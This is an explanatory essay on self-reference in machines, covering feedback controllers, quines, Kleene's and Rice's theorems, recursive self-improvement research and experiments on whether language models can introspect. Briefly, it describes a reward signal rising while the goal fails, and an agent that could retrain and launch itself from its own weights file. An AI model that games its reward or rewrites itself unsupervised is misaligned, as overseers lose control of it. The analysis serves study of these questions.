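# Self-reference in artificial intelligence: systems that correct, organise, reproduce, teach and modify themselves

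## What counts as self-reference in a machine

A machine is self-referential when it contains, uses or acts on a representation of itself. Examples include a program that prints its own source code and one that edits the file it runs from. The subject has roots in the mathematical logic of the 1930s and in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which developed in the 1940s.

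In *Varieties of Self-Reference*, the philosopher Steven Bartlett (1987) listed the kinds that artificial intelligence studied at the time: self-correcting, self-regulating, self-organising and self-reproducing systems, and systems capable of self-initiated learning. The list is one entry in a much longer inventory that also includes the paradoxes of set theory, self-amending laws, inflation and puns. Bartlett declined to define what all these have in common and did not try to show that the varieties were independent of one another. That is reasonable for an inventory, but it leaves the entry on machines rather mixed, since it covers self-reproducing machines that carry a complete description of themselves as well as self-regulating ones, which can be as simple as a strip of metal that bends when it gets warm.

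The essay introduced *Self-Reference: Reflections on Reflexivity*, a volume that Bartlett edited with the philosopher Peter Suber. The book ends with Suber's bibliography, the first general one on the subject, which has more than 1,200 citations and is the best record of what people then counted as the literature. The thirteen essays in between cover topics such as natural language, the liar paradox, free choice, relativism and the novel *Tristram Shandy*. None is devoted to machines, which the introduction discusses for about half a page.

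The 1987 inventory does not list self-modification under AI, though it does list "rules permitting self-modification" under game theory. Self-modification has since become a main subject of AI research. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) traces today's self-rewriting software to work on self-referential learning that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the same year as the inventory. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines how well the evidence supports claims of self-improvement, cites at least seven surveys of self-improving or "self-evolving" AI.

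### One heating controller

Suppose a small computer runs an electric heater in one room. Every ten minutes it reads a thermometer and sets the heater's power. It is 0 °C outside, the room loses a tenth of its temperature in each ten-minute step, and each kilowatt of heating adds one degree per step. If *T* is the temperature now and *u* the power in kilowatts, the temperature one step later is

*T*′ = *T* − 0.1*T* + *u*.

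The controller follows the formula *u* = *K*(20 − *T*), where *K* is a setting called the gain, so it heats in proportion to how far the room is below 20 °C. With *K* = 0.4 the room settles at 16 °C, where heating and heat loss are both 1.6 degrees per step; with *K* = 0.9 it settles at 18 °C. Holding a chosen variable within limits in this way is self-regulation. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how a machine could regain stability after a disturbance its builder had not foreseen.

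If the controller has three thermometers, one might fail and read 31 °C while the others read 18 °C. The average is then above 22 °C, so a controller that used the average would switch the heater off in a cold room. A better program compares the three readings, flags the odd one (self-monitoring) and leaves it out (self-correction). The mathematician John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) addressed the general problem of getting dependable results from undependable parts. Bartlett also counts error-detecting codes here, because the extra digits that reveal errors in a message also reveal errors in themselves.

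The controller can also retune itself. Suppose a second routine checks the day's average temperature every night and raises *K* by 0.1 if the average was below 19.5 °C. The average stays at or below 19 °C for every *K* up to 1.9, so the routine keeps raising the gain. Beyond 1.9, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects. The room temperature then swings more and more widely between too hot and too cold until the heater reaches its limits, even though each routine works as its programmer intended.

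Self-initiated learning goes further because the system chooses what to learn from. When the house is empty, the controller might run the heater at full power for ten minutes, then switch it off, to measure how quickly the room gains and loses heat. It might choose whichever test is likely to improve its estimates most. In *A Possibility for Implementing Curiosity and Boredom in Model-Building Neural Controllers* (1991), Schmidhuber asked how to build such curiosity into a controller.

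Self-organisation requires more than one controller. If each of forty flats has a controller that waits a random few minutes whenever the building's voltage sags, the heaters can end up taking turns, although nobody wrote a schedule and no controller has any information about the other flats beyond the voltage. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), Ashby asked whether a machine could obey fixed laws and still change its own organisation.

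The controller can copy its program to a second device. If the copy includes the copying routine, the second device can supply a third, and the program reproduces, although someone still has to manufacture the devices. Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) dealt with the harder case, in which the machine also builds the copy's body. In the simplest form of self-modification, the controller rewrites its program, for instance by replacing the formula for *u* with one that also uses the weather forecast.

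### Feedback, self-description and self-modification

Three different properties run through these examples, and people often confuse them.

Feedback means that a system's output returns as its input. A heater warms a room, and the room's temperature then controls the heater. Nothing in this loop needs to represent the controller, and the bending metal strip in an old thermostat doesn't represent anything. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* that one can describe a thermostat as intending to keep the room at a constant temperature without believing that it has intentions. The "self" in "self-regulating" is often only a way of talking, too.

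Self-reference in machines does not seem to require a positive feedback loop, in which an increase anywhere eventually causes a further increase, although Bartlett suggested that it "appears essentially to require" one. The heating loop is negative, because a rise in temperature leads to less heating. A controller that stores a copy of its own program but never reads it has a representation of itself without any loop.

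A system's stored copy of itself is a self-description, an encoding inside the system from which one could recover its structure. A self-description can be complete without containing an endless series of nested descriptions. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code without reading it from outside, show this, as does the recursion theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938.

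Abramsky and colleagues set a stricter test than the definition above. They hold that a living system becomes self-referential once its representation of itself includes that representation. A controller that models its heater and thermometers but not the model itself would fail this test. They also distinguish a whole referring to one of its parts, which is safe, from a whole referring to itself, which can but need not lead to paradox. For example, the set of all sets that do not belong to themselves is contradictory, since it belongs to itself exactly if it does not, but the set of all sets that do belong to themselves produces no contradiction of this kind.

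Physical machines can avoid the paradoxes that arise with sets, because machines run in time. In an electric bell, the current powers a magnet, and the magnet pulls open the contact through which the current flows. Described without time, this is a contradiction, because the current flows if and only if it does not. In the bell, the current flows, stops and flows again, and the bell rings. Abramsky and colleagues answer the paradoxes in general this way, by treating them as processes that unfold in time. This does not remove every difficulty. Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop also relies on a machine applied to a description of itself, and there the difficulty is that a process may go on for ever.

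Self-modification is a change that a system makes to whatever determines its own later behaviour. It does not require self-description. The nightly routine that raises *K* changes how the controller behaves but contains no description of the controller's program. Similarly, a neural network's internal numbers change millions of times during training, but the network does not need to contain a copy of them.

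It is hard to say where self-modification begins. A changing system is usually described by its state, here the temperature *T*, and its transition rule, the formula that gives the next state from the present one. If *K* belongs to the rule, retuning *K* modifies the rule. But one could equally treat the pair (*T*, *K*) as the state, and then a single larger rule covers the retuning and never changes. The same redescription works even for a controller that rewrites its whole program. A program is a text of instructions, and an interpreter is another program, or ultimately the circuitry, that reads the instructions and carries them out. When the controller rewrites its program, the interpreter stays the same and only the text in memory changes.

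A program that rewrites itself can compute nothing that some fixed program could not, so as far as computability goes, self-modification is only a manner of speaking. It still matters in practice, because tests run on a controller while it uses one formula do not cover a formula that it adopts later.

Abramsky and colleagues sort changes in a system into levels. At the lowest level, individual things change state, as when the room warms from 17 °C to 18 °C. One level up, the model that defines their behaviour changes, as when the controller gets a new formula. Above that, the language for writing models changes, as when the controller gains a way to express forecasts. They add that most programming languages, by design, provide no means of changing code while it runs. Brian Cantwell Smith described an exception in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), a language in which a running program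 can inspect and alter its own execution. The AI system Gödel Agent also rewrites itself, by "monkey patching", which means replacing pieces of a program while it runs, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

Computer scientists call the part of a system that does the task the object level. The meta level is the part that reasons about the object level or changes it. The formula for *u* is at the object level and the nightly retuning is at the meta level. A third routine could revise the retuning. Suber invented Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move, to explore this structure in law. Players may amend even Rule 101, which tells them to obey the rules. Abramsky and colleagues relay Suber's observation that a program to referee Nomic would be as hard to manage as the game, since somebody would have to keep modifying the program to match the rules.

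### Goals, agents and the "self" that improves

Whether a change is an improvement depends on a standard, such as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the controller's utility is −(*T* − 20)² − *E*/2, where *E* is the energy it uses in kilowatt-hours. A night at 18 °C using 4 kilowatt-hours scores −6 and a night at 19 °C using 8 scores −5, so the warmer night ranks higher. If *E*/2 is replaced with *E*, the scores become −8 and −9, which reverses the ranking. A system that can edit its utility function can therefore change which of its future actions count as good.

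In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Reward differs from utility, which ranks outcomes in the world. Reward is a signal the machine receives, so a heating system with a broken thermometer can get a higher reward while the room stays cold.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It can answer questions and write programs by continuing a text, but on its own it only produces text. An agent acts, observes the result and acts again in pursuit of a goal. Programmers turn a language model into an agent by surrounding it with a scaffold, ordinary code that supplies tools, memory and a loop. Many researchers call this scaffold a harness.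 The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) counts prompts, tools, memory, skill libraries, the code that coordinates them and, at the extreme, the agent's own source code as parts of the harness.

A self-modifying agent has at least two parts it might change, its weights and its scaffold, and it matters which one people mean. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA as self-rewriting agents that modify their own scaffolds or implementations. Code suits this because an agent can edit it directly and then run the edited version to make the next edit.

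The stronger notion is recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at making further improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A controller that retunes *K* every night for a year fails this test even if the house becomes more comfortable, but it would pass if it rewrote its retuning routine and then found good settings faster. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents with bodies, applies a similarly strict definition and finds that most of the work it reviews reaches self-improvement but few systems make a recursive update. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) (a separate survey with the same main title as the one on harnesses) also holds that repeated optimisation alone does not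 establish recursion. In Wen's reading, existing systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings but have not shown reliably accelerating improvement.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The essay starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Good's argument, the improvement comes from machines building better successors, so no machine has to represent or alter itself.

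The evidence Salvaggio discusses requires an even broader sense of the word. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI assistance. The system speeding itself up in this case is the company, including its staff, computers and code as well as its models.

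Each kind of system has its founding work, and six of these nine appeared before 1970.

| Kind of system | Work | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Self-describing | Kleene, 1938 | Can a program make use of its own complete text? |
| Self-organising | Ashby, 1947 | Can a machine obey fixed laws and still change its own organisation? |
| Self-regulating | Ashby, 1952 | How can a machine regain stability after an unforeseen disturbance? |
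| Self-correcting | Von Neumann, 1956 | How can unreliable parts give reliable results? |
| Recursively self-improving | Good, 1965 | What follows once machines design better machines? |
| Self-reproducing | Von Neumann, 1966 | Can a machine build another that is as complex as itself and can build in turn? |
| Self-monitoring | Smith, 1984 | How can a running program inspect its own execution? |
| Learning on its own initiative | Schmidhuber, 1991 | How can a controller seek out what will improve its model of the world? |
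| Self-modifying | Schmidhuber, 2003 (the Gödel machine) | When is a program justified in rewriting any part of itself? |

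## Self-description in programs

A program cannot store its full text word for word inside itself. If it held the text as a string of characters, that string would be part of the program, so it would have to contain a complete copy of itself plus the rest of the program. No finite string can do this, because the copy alone would be as long as the whole string.

It can still produce that text. The easy way is to open the file that holds the program and print it, but programmers regard that as cheating, and a quine has to manage without it. This line of Python is a quine:

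```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The line has two statements. The first gives the name `c` to the 21 characters between the quotation marks. The second prints `c % c`. When a percent sign stands between a string and a value, Python fills the blank in the string with the value. The blank here is `%r`, which stands for "the value, in quotation marks", and `%%` is the code for an ordinary percent sign. Python works through the string from left to right:

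1. It copies `c = ` unchanged.
2. At `%r` it inserts the value, which is `c` again, as `'c = %r; print(c %% c)'`.
3. It copies `; print(c ` unchanged.
4. It turns `%%` into `%`.
5. It copies ` c)` unchanged.

Joined together, the pieces are the 41 characters of the original line.

The program uses one string twice. Python follows the codes in the string as instructions when it appears to the left of the percent sign, but copies them as data when it appears to the right. The string has a blank in place of a copy of itself, and the program fills the blank as it runs. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its blueprint in the same two ways.

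The web page *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates the point with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror. The robot reads its own program in the reflection and copies it onto a board. Since the copy is outside the robot, it does not have to contain another copy. In the quine, the printed output corresponds to the board.

Programs can do more with their text than print it. The line

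```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

prints 51, which is its own length in characters. A programmer could put any other operation in place of `len`, as long as the same change goes into the string.

In *Algebra of Self-Expression*, Moss (2023) used two small systems of equations to classify quines and concluded that quines in all languages are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". The classification covers quines that work by applying a program to its own text, but not yet those that substitute a string into itself, like the Python line above. Moss also notes that programs can form cycles of any length, in which each program prints the next and the last prints the first.

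### Kleene's recursion theorem

Quines are one case of a general theorem, which Kleene stated and proved in two lines of a short 1938 paper. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that students once asked Kleene how he found the proof, and he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with one of the assumptions.

The theorem applies to any procedure *f* that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. Logicians call such an *f* a total computable function. For every such *f*, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. On every input, either both give the same output or neither ever finishes. The program *e* is a fixed point of *f* in its behaviour, though usually not in its text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the example of numbering all programs and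 letting *f* add one to the number. This *f* changes every program's text, but some program still behaves exactly like the next one in the list.

To prove the theorem, for any program *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the text of this program: "Run *x* on the text of *x*. If that gives a result, treat the result as a program and run it on the input." Writing *b*(*x*) only requires pasting *x* into a template, so it always finishes, even if running *x* on its own text would not. Some program *k* takes *x*, writes *b*(*x*) and applies *f* to it. Now let *e* be *b*(*k*). Running *e* means running *k* on the text of *k*, which gives *f*(*b*(*k*)), and then running that result on the input. Since *b*(*k*) is *e*, the result is *f*(*e*), so *e* runs *f*(*e*).

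The theorem lets a programmer write "my own text" anywhere in a program. Take any procedure *A* with two inputs, a program text *r* and an ordinary input *w*. Let *f*(*r*) be the program "on input *w*, run *A* on *r* and *w*". By Kleene's theorem, some program *e* behaves the same as *f*(*e*), so *e* runs *A* on its own text and *w*. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, points out that such a program computes its text in the first part of its run, as the quine does, rather than starting with it.

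One of Fenner's exercises is to write a program that prints "That's me!" when its input is its own text and "Nope, not me" otherwise. Another example gives a quick proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses a program that searches all the proofs in a formal system of mathematics for a proof that the program itself runs for ever, and stops if it finds one. If the system proves only true statements, the program cannot find such a proof, because it would then stop and the proved statement would be false. So the program runs for ever, and the system cannot prove that it does.

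### Programs that run themselves

A program's text is a complete self-description, but someone who has the text may still not know what the program will do. The obvious way to find out is to run it, and by Kleene's recursion theorem a program can run its own text.

Fenner describes a program that only runs its own text on its input. It never finishes, because the program computes its text and starts to interpret it, the interpreted copy does the same, and no copy ever gives an answer. The quine technique keeps the program's text finite but doesn't prevent this endless regress when the program runs. Another of Fenner's programs runs itself on an empty input and then gives the opposite answer. Accepting would require it to reject, and vice versa, so it must also run for ever.

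A bounded self-simulator avoids this problem by running its own text for at most *T* steps, then stopping and keeping a record of what happened. It always finishes, but it cannot record its whole run. Simulating each step takes at least one step, and recovering the text takes more, so the full run is always longer than *T*. If *T* is 1,000 and recovering the text takes 600 steps, the record contains those 600 steps and the first 400 steps of the simulation that follows.

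Self-simulation is more useful in a program with two modes. The heating controller of the previous section could set the heater from its formula by day. At night it could recover its own text and simulate its daytime mode on last week's temperatures. The daytime mode does not simulate anything, so this simulation can finish well within the bound.

### Rice's theorem and the limits of evaluation

Any bounded simulation covers only finitely many inputs and steps, and no analysis of the program's text can settle the rest in general. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on how a program behaves and not on how it is written, such as giving an answer on every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

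The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives Rice's theorem from Turing's result on halting, but Kleene's theorem gives a shorter proof. Suppose a procedure *D* could decide whether a program's behaviour has the property in question. Pick a program *a* that has the property and a program *b* that lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that runs *D* on its own text, then behaves as *b* if *D* outputs yes and as *a* if *D* outputs no. This program lacks the property if *D* outputs yes and has it if *D* outputs no, so *D* is wrong in both cases.

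Suppose a utility function scores programs by their behaviour, and some program scores higher than the current one, *p*. Scoring higher than *p* is then a property of behaviour that some programs have and *p* lacks, so no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement.

Kleene's theorem also implies that any automatic rewriter that always finishes leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. That program may be useless, but its existence means that no such rewriter improves the behaviour of every program.

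Rice's theorem does not cover properties such as length or speed, which depend on more than a program's behaviour. Some of these properties are easy to check, but Fenner proves that no procedure can turn every program into the shortest one with the same behaviour. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to one program after another until an output is longer than the program the programmer wrote, then behaves like that output. The programmer's program would be shorter than the output and behave the same way, so the output could not be the shortest. A similar argument shows that no procedure can even guarantee an output no longer than the square of the minimum length.

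All these results concern procedures that must work for every program, so they still allow more limited checks. People can often prove that a particular rewrite is safe, for instance that `2 * n` may replace `n + n` in a calculation with whole numbers. Bounded tests also always give an answer. Running a new program on a hundred chosen tasks, for up to a million steps each, shows whether it solves those tasks within the limit, but not whether it would solve others. A checker can also reject every rewrite that it cannot prove safe, so that it never approves a bad one, although it will turn down some good ones.

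Restricting the language helps even more. If the heating controller may change only its gain *K*, arithmetic is enough to identify which changes are improvements, without trying them. Each ten-minute step multiplies the room's distance from its settling temperature by 0.9 − *K*, so the room settles for any gain from 0 up to but not including 1.9, at a temperature of 20*K*/(*K* + 0.1) degrees. Raising *K* within that range therefore always brings the settling temperature closer to 20 °C.

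A real computer has finite memory, so exhaustive simulation could in principle decide how any program on it behaves. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so this is practical only for tiny machines.

### Does lasting self-improvement need a full self-description?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, combine self-simulation, evaluation and modification in one program. A simulator runs the program's own text for at most *T* steps and records the result. An evaluator turns the record into a verdict, such as a score. A modifier uses the verdict and the text to write a successor, which then runs and repeats the process. The "introspection" in the title means this kind of self-simulation, not awareness. They show that the construction is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine when the evaluator accepts only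 rewrites proved to be beneficial.

In their derivation, they mistakenly apply Kleene's theorem directly to the procedure "simulate, evaluate, modify". This yields a program that behaves the same as its own rewrite, so the rewrite doesn't improve it. They want a program that *outputs* its rewrite, which they can get by applying the theorem to a procedure that returns the text of a program that prints the rewrite. The mistake is easy to fix, and the formal definition in their appendix already describes the right program. They also say, incorrectly, that Kleene's theorem requires the bound *T*. Fenner's exercise shows that programs can simulate themselves without a bound. The bound ensures that the simulation ends and the program can go on to the evaluation.

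According to the paper's completeness theorem, a program of this kind can reach every possible program text in finitely many steps, with every program before the last still working. The proof uses a modifier that counts through all possible strings, storing each in a spare region of the program, and an evaluator that accepts everything. Once the stored string is the desired text, another modifier outputs it. But under the paper's definition, a program's stored evaluator and modifier determine its successor, so each program follows exactly one path. A program whose modifier always returns the text unchanged never becomes anything else, so the theorem as worded is false for that program. The proof shows only that for every target text, some modifier leads to it. This result is much weaker, since a modifier that outputs the target reaches it in one step.

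The necessity theorem goes in the other direction. It concerns systems that can write any prescribed content into any region of their own text, leave the rest unchanged, and keep this ability afterwards. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system computes its own edits and is not given its text from outside. An empty edit produces a successor identical to the original, so a system that outputs its successor must be able to output its own complete text. Because a finite text cannot contain itself word for word, the system must store a description and have machinery to expand it, as a quine does.

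The proof assumes that a system modifies itself by writing out its whole successor, but many systems edit themselves in place. The controller's nightly routine changes only *K*, and a program that can write to every memory address can overwrite any part of itself without a description of the other parts. For such a program, the empty edit means doing nothing. The proof also assumes that the system does not get its code from outside, which matters just as much because ordinary programs can read their own files. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system which gets its code from its environment needs no stored description, but they do not count it as autonomous. Even if both assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the system needs a description and something to expand it. It does not show that the system must simulate or evaluate itself, although the theorem's conclusion includes the whole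 architecture.

Their main claim, a conjecture, is that a system can keep modifying itself recursively, without human help, only if it starts out with this architecture, including an adequate description of everything that is to improve. They call this point the introspection threshold, after von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. They add that crossing it would not guarantee better performance.

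The theorems fall well short of the conjecture, because they concern the ability to make *every* edit, and lasting improvement may need only some. A system could have a fixed core that it never describes or changes, consisting of an interpreter that can run any program placed in an editable region. By changing only that region, the system can acquire any behaviour that a program can have, including any method of looking for further improvements. The fixed core makes the system somewhat slower but does not limit its behaviour. If the editable region is counted as the real "self", which the system must still describe, then a full self-description means only a description of the parts that change, and the conjecture is much weaker than it seemed.

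Zhang and colleagues care most about large language models. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. If its context window, the text it can take in at once, holds 4 megabytes, the weights are 50,000 times too large to fit. Zhang and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason to think current models are below the threshold. They regard an agent that rewrites its scaffold but not its model as only partly self-modifying. On a digital computer, a model's weights are a finite string of bits that a program can copy exactly. Zhang and colleagues' argument that a model could describe its own weights only approximately, because weights are numbers and not symbols, is therefore mistaken for such models.

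The size of the context window also doesn't determine whether an agent has a complete self-description, because programs routinely copy and edit files much larger than their working memory, one piece at a time. An agent with access to its own weights file could write a training program, run it on the file and start the resulting model without any weights passing through its context. The file is a complete description of the agent, but the agent has a self-description only if the disk counts as part of it rather than part of its environment.

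A model whose weights exceed its context neither refutes nor confirms the conjecture. Refuting it would require a system that keeps getting better at improving itself without a full self-description, and confirming it would require showing that systems stall because they lack one. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models which revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds. But the main studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, and one of them suggests a different cause, the lack of reliable outside feedback. They also discuss model collapse, the decline that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models, but accept that it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. They ran no experiments of their own. A direct test would give two otherwise identical agents the same tasks and feedback, let only one of them read and change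 its own weights, and compare how long each keeps improving.

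## Self-monitoring

A system monitors itself when it gathers information about its own internal state or performance while it runs. Even a complete self-description leaves this information out. The heating controller's text, for example, contains the formula for *u* but not the fact that a thermometer failed this morning.

Having a self-model, reading one's actual state and reporting it truthfully are different abilities. Suppose a heater's controller stores the line "the heater draws 2 kilowatts", which a programmer copied from the manual. This line is part of a self-model, but it stays the same if the heater burns out. A sensor on the heater's cable reads the actual state. Even when that reading is correct, the controller may wrongly display "heating normally" because the programmer connected the display to the heater's command signal instead of the sensor.

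A harder case is a controller that a manufacturer has trained on the logs of 10,000 others of the same model. It predicts when its own heater will come on with 95% accuracy, but without using any information about itself. Its predictions are accurate because it has learned how such controllers usually behave and is itself typical. One test is to lower its gain *K* without giving it the new value, and see whether its predictions change. Another is to train a different device on the same logs and have it predict the controller's behaviour. If that device does equally well, the controller has no privileged access to itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger, which people can feel in themselves but only infer in others.

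Language models can partly estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The clues are in the text, which anyone can read, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an experiment in which models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models.

### 3-Lisp and causal connection

Brian Cantwell Smith introduced the self-inspecting language 3-Lisp in his 1982 doctoral thesis. Programs normally cannot access their interpreter's environment (the table of variables and their values) or its continuation (a record of what remains to be done after the current step). A 3-Lisp programmer can write a reflective procedure, which runs as part of the interpreter and receives both as ordinary data.

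Suppose a program is about to compute `width * height`, but `height` has no value. Most programs would stop with an error. A reflective procedure placed around the multiplication can search the environment, find that `height` is missing, set it to 3 and resume the continuation, so the multiplication goes ahead.

The interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it has its own interpreter, which has another, in an infinite tower. No computer could run them all, but almost every level would predictably run the standard interpreter on the level below, so the implementation leaves those levels out. When a program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation works out what environment and continuation the interpreter above would have had if it had been running all along. It adds another level if the reflective code itself calls for one, and drops back down once only standard interpreting remains.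 At any moment, a program has used only finitely many levels. A quine similarly computes its text instead of storing it.

Smith required a causal connection in both directions between a self-representation and what it represents. If the program's state changes, the representation must change, and if a reflective procedure edits the representation, the running program must change. For example, setting `height` to 3 in the environment changes the result of the multiplication. The heater's sensor meets only the first half of this requirement, because editing its reading does nothing to the heater, and the line from the manual meets neither half.

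Monitoring takes less computation if the monitoring code receives only a few chosen measurements, such as running time. Hickinbotham and Stepney point out in *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation* that such measurements show what a system has done but not how, which makes it harder to decide what to change. The controller's nightly retuning has this weakness, because a day's average can look acceptable even when the temperature swings widely.

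### Deciding whether to think longer

Self-monitoring also helps a program decide when to stop computing and act. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action, and weighed the time it takes against how much it is expected to improve what the program then does.

Suppose the controller must choose between two plans for the night. Plan A scores −6 for certain. Plan B is untried and will score either −2 or −12, with equal probability, so its average is −7 and plan A looks better. A simulation would reveal plan B's score. Half the time the controller would switch to B and score −2, and half the time it would stay with A and score −6, for an average of −4. The simulation therefore raises the average score by 2 points, and the controller should run it if the electricity and delay would lower the score by less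 than that. If plan B could score only −6.5 or −7.5, the simulation would not raise the score, because neither result would change the choice.

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, which could lead to another infinite regress. Russell and Wefald used estimates that took little computation, and valued each computation as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. But if it takes two simulations to show that plan B is better, and neither alone would change the choice, the program assigns each a value of zero and runs neither.

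None of this requires privileged access. The controller needs rough estimates of its own uncertainty and of how long a simulation takes, and it could learn to make both from other controllers' logs, as long as it remains a typical controller.

### Do language models predict themselves better than outsiders do?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models predict their own answers better than other models trained on the same records of those answers. Each model had to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the second character, without writing out any reasoning. Without training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 70B, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on records of Llama's answers. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and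 GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training records did not close the gap.

They also changed a model's behaviour and checked whether its predictions about itself changed to match. After further training on 1,000 answers from another model, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although this training included no questions about itself. This is good evidence that the model was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

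Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, starting to compute the answer and then extracting its second character. This would explain why they failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also make the achievement more modest, since a pocket calculator can "predict" its own answer to 7 × 8 by working it out, without representing anything about itself. The advantage disappeared when the question was whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%, so general knowledge of how models behave was enough.

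Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict its own behaviour better than the other's simply because it is more similar to itself. To control for similarity, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, included near twins among their 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", they compared the probability a model gave each sentence with its answer when asked which was better. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a near twin's. All the correlations were weak, never above 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

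These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result does not refute Binder and colleagues. The test is also very strict, because a model that predicts its answers by simulating itself would show no advantage over a near twin that can do the same and get almost the same answers.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state directly, which removed the need to choose an outsider. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to one layer while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. The prompt was the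 same with and without an injection.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey counted only answers that reported the injection before mentioning the word, since a model could otherwise infer the injection from its own output. The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

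The same injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that they do not simply make "yes" more likely. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming detections as a pretext for talking about the injected concept, such as bread. When invited to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the model still reported detections at a rate of 18%.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the "bread" pattern before that reply, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, and gave a made-up reason. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the answer depended on the model's earlier state, as a causal connection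 requires.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The models reported injections much more often than they named them correctly, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Their control questions were closer to the original question than Lindsey's. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected real injections more often than this at the same setting, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

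*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the model Gemma detects patterns injected into it. Some of Gemma's internal features promote the answer "no" by default. Injected patterns activate other features that suppress the first group, which allows Gemma to answer "yes". Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it gave false alarms as often as it detected injections. Removing a pattern associated with refusing requests raised the finished assistant's detection rate about sixfold.

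| Model | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | about 40% | – | 42.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
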